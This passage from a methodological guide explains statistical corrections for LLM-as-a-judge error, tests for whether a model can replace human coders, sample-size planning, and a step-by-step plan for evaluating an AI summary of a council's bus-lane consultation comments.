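So about 167 of the 1,000 summaries omit a minority view. The judge flags 117 of them and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 83 of the other 833, for a total of 200 flags. The total is only slightly too high, but more than 40% of the flags are wrong.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval. When omissions are uncommon, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were .80 instead of .90, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

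The correction assumes that the people's labels are right, that the judge does better than chance and that its error rates in the sample hold for all the summaries. To compare two sides, the evaluator also has to know whether the error rates are the same for both. In this example, they aren't:

| | Supporters' views | Opponents' views |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that really omit one | 15% | 20% |
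| Judge's sensitivity | .80 | .60 |
| Judge's specificity | .85 | .95 |
| Summaries the judge flags | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Estimate using the average error rates | 24.6% | 10.0% |
| Estimate using each side's own error rates | 15% | 20% |

Averaged over the two sides, the judge's sensitivity is still .70 and its specificity .90. But correcting the omission rates with those averages makes the tool appear to omit supporters' views more than twice as often as opponents', although it actually omits opponents' views more often. The correction also widens the false gap from about nine percentage points to 15.

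*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real reversal of this kind. Two AI models answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen because it was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead, which is too wide to be useful.

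Errors in labelling opinions can also affect mainly one side. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three open models labelled tweets about abortion. According to the correct labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but the models labelled only 28% to 44% as opposed because they labelled many opposing tweets neutral.

An evaluator who can't measure the error rates for every kind of case should say so. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It estimated the model's error rates from 164 pairs of comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, and the study calls applying the same rates to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption".

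### Combining human and machine labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method that makes no assumptions about how the model goes wrong. It has four steps:

1. Have the judge label all the summaries.
2. Have people label a random sample, which the judge also labels.
3. Within the sample, find the difference between the people's average and the judge's.
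4. Add that difference to the judge's overall average.

Suppose the judge flags 20% of the 1,000 summaries. It flags 22% of another random sample of 200, and people find omissions in 18% of that sample. The judge's rate was four percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimate is 20% minus four points, or 16%. The judge's errors can differ between sides without biasing this estimate. To compare the sides, the evaluator does the calculation separately for each.

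A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight, w, for how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = people's rate in the sample + w × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate in the sample)

With w = 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge and is 18%. With w = 1, it is 16%, as before. PPI++ sets w to the value that should give the most precise estimate. For this judge, that is about .5, so the estimate is 17%.

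The table compares the methods for a judge with sensitivity .70 and specificity .90, assuming a true omission rate of 16.7%. The data are 200 human-checked summaries and 1,000 others labelled only by the judge.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.2 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±8.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.6 points |
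| PPI++ | ±4.5 points |

For this judge, correcting for sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate than using the 200 human labels alone. Even with unlimited summaries to label, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need just over .90 on both to beat the human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

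The Rogan and Gladen correction has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs a human-checked sample that resembles the full set. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the sample contains a larger share of omissions than the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

Design-based supervised learning corrects individual codes so that researchers can use them in a later analysis, such as a test of whether disabled residents raise parking more often than other residents. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced it. A model codes every comment, and people code a random selection, with a known chance of selection for each comment. Comments that people don't read keep the model's code. The others get an adjusted one:

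adjusted code = model's code + (human code − model's code) ÷ chance of selection

Suppose people read one comment in ten and find an objection to losing disabled parking that the model missed. The adjusted code for that comment is 0 + (1 − 0) ÷ .1, or 10, because it represents itself and nine others that nobody checked. A code of 10 makes no sense for a single comment, but totals and averages are still accurate.

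The chance of selection can vary between comments, so the council could have people read half the comments from disabled residents and one in 20 of the rest. The method had low bias across 18 text-coding tasks, but it depends on accurate human codes.

### Deciding whether a model can replace a coder

Sometimes the council wants to know whether a model can take over a coder's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test in which at least three people label 50 to 100 items:

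1. Set one person's labels aside.
2. For each item, see whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
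5. Repeat for every person, adjusting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at .10 for online workers, .15 for skilled annotators and .20 for experts. They tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some version of the instructions.

The allowance can let a model pass even when it misses a rare theme. Suppose three coders all mark the same eight of 100 bus-lane comments as objecting to the loss of disabled parking, and a model marks none. The model ties with each coder on the other 92 comments, so its share is .92 and the coder's is 1. With an allowance of .20, the model has to beat .80, and it passes without finding any of the objections. With an allowance of .10, it fails because .92 is not significantly above .90. Calderon and colleagues suggest modified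 versions of the test for uneven labels and minority opinions, and the council should use one of these for a theme this rare.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that would catch the problem. The test calculates Krippendorff's alpha for panels of three human labels, then replaces one label in each panel with the model's and recalculates alpha. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than a tenth. In the parking example, alpha would fall from 1 to .47. The test also works when different people label different items, as often happens in large projects.

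Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, 35% of the combinations of model and dataset passed, and 47% passed with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test. But a model could pass for the whole panel and fail for one group. On a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed overall, and three of them failed when the researchers used only the ratings by Latinx people. The test also can't detect mistakes that a model shares with the human coders.

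### How the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion

Two models that both look accurate can lead to different conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science. The researchers then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos took more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models' labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest models' labels did so for half.

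The most common error was missing a real difference. But a researcher could have picked from these models and a few wordings of the prompt to make a non-existent difference look statistically significant in 94% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Within the study, though, higher accuracy reduced the risk without removing it.

The statistical corrections reduced false findings to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone often avoided false findings better than using 100,000 model labels.

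Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* to show why accuracy isn't enough. The true treatment effect was 1. A coder that was 85% accurate and made random errors produced an estimate of .62. Two coders that were about 94% accurate produced estimates further from the truth, .37 and 1.43, because they missed cases mainly in one group.

Yang and Wang then had eight models score essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's effect size was .44 with the original human scores and ranged from .19 to .35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores didn't give the estimate closest to .44. In a second study, on how Russian state television reports economic news, using some of the models reversed the original finding.

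In Baumann and colleagues' study, the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. But wording can matter much more for a particular task. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), a model's accuracy at sorting questions into types ranged from .61 to .90 depending on how the instructions were worded. Accuracy was more stable on tasks that depended on factual knowledge.

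Results also vary when AI agents do the whole analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses, and the agents disagreed roughly as much as human teams had. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found differences even between runs with identical settings, and recommends doing many runs and using models from at least two companies. A council that tries several models and prompts should therefore publish all the results, because otherwise it could choose the report it preferred.

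### How many opinions a comparison needs

Suppose a tool's summaries cover 80% of supporters' comments and 75% of opponents'. To detect a difference of this size 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference, an evaluator needs this many comments from each side:

n = (1.96 + .84)² × (.80 × .20 + .75 × .25) ÷ (.80 − .75)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the .84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the number.

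A group of eight comments is too small for a comparison this fine, because each comment changes the coverage rate by 12.5 percentage points. Even if a summary covered all eight, the tool's true coverage of such comments could plausibly be as low as 63%. But eight comments are enough to reveal a drastic failure. If the summary covered none of them, a true coverage rate of 75% or 80% would be very hard to believe.

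The council can check whether its own summary covers these eight people by comparing their comments with the summary, without a statistical test. The sample size matters for claims about how the tool treats small groups in general. With eight comments per consultation, collecting 1,090 comments would take about 137 consultations. But if all eight comments make the same point, a summary will usually include or omit them together. In the extreme case, each consultation would provide only one independent result, and the evaluator would need about 1,090 consultations for each group.

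### A plan for the bus-lane consultation

With 100 comments, people can read them all. A council with 50,000 comments could have people code a random sample and use design-based supervised learning to correct the model's codes for the rest. *In your own words* (2026), a study of free-text survey answers, checked 24 themes against human labels on 100 random responses each, and separately looked for themes its method had missed. A random 100 may contain few examples of a rare theme, so the council should also sample comments that the model assigned to each rare theme.

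For the bus lane, the evaluation would run in this order:

1. Before running the tool, freeze the comments, units, codebook, model and instructions. Decide how much space each view should get, and require a mention of any view that at least five people hold.
2. Have three people code all 100 comments without seeing any AI labels. Include a disabled resident who uses the parking bays. Keep everyone's original codes, then settle the disagreements.
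3. Run the tool 20 times, having decided beforehand that the first run will be the draft. Repeat with another company's model and with reworded instructions, and record which findings change.
4. Check every claim and number in the draft against the comments. Then look for every view in the codebook, and compare its share of the draft with the space it should get.
5. Summarise versions of the comments in which each side takes a turn as the majority, to measure the tool's slant. Plant omissions in other summaries, half of them against each side, to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each.
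6. Have the judge compare every comment with the draft, one at a time. Ask a person to read each comment that the judge can't match, and a random sample of those that it can.
7. Send each resident the draft, her own comment and the sentence that covers it, if there is one. Ask separately about her own view, fairness to the whole group and agreement, then ask what is missing or wrong. Follow up with all eight people who wrote about disabled parking.
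8. Correct the draft, then repeat steps 4 and 6, because a correction can introduce a new error.
9. Publish the codebook, the instructions, the results of every run, the judge's error rates for each side, and approval and reply rates for each view. Add the coders' original labels, without residents' names, and list the disagreements that remain. Give a range for any count that depends on disputed comments, and print those comments.
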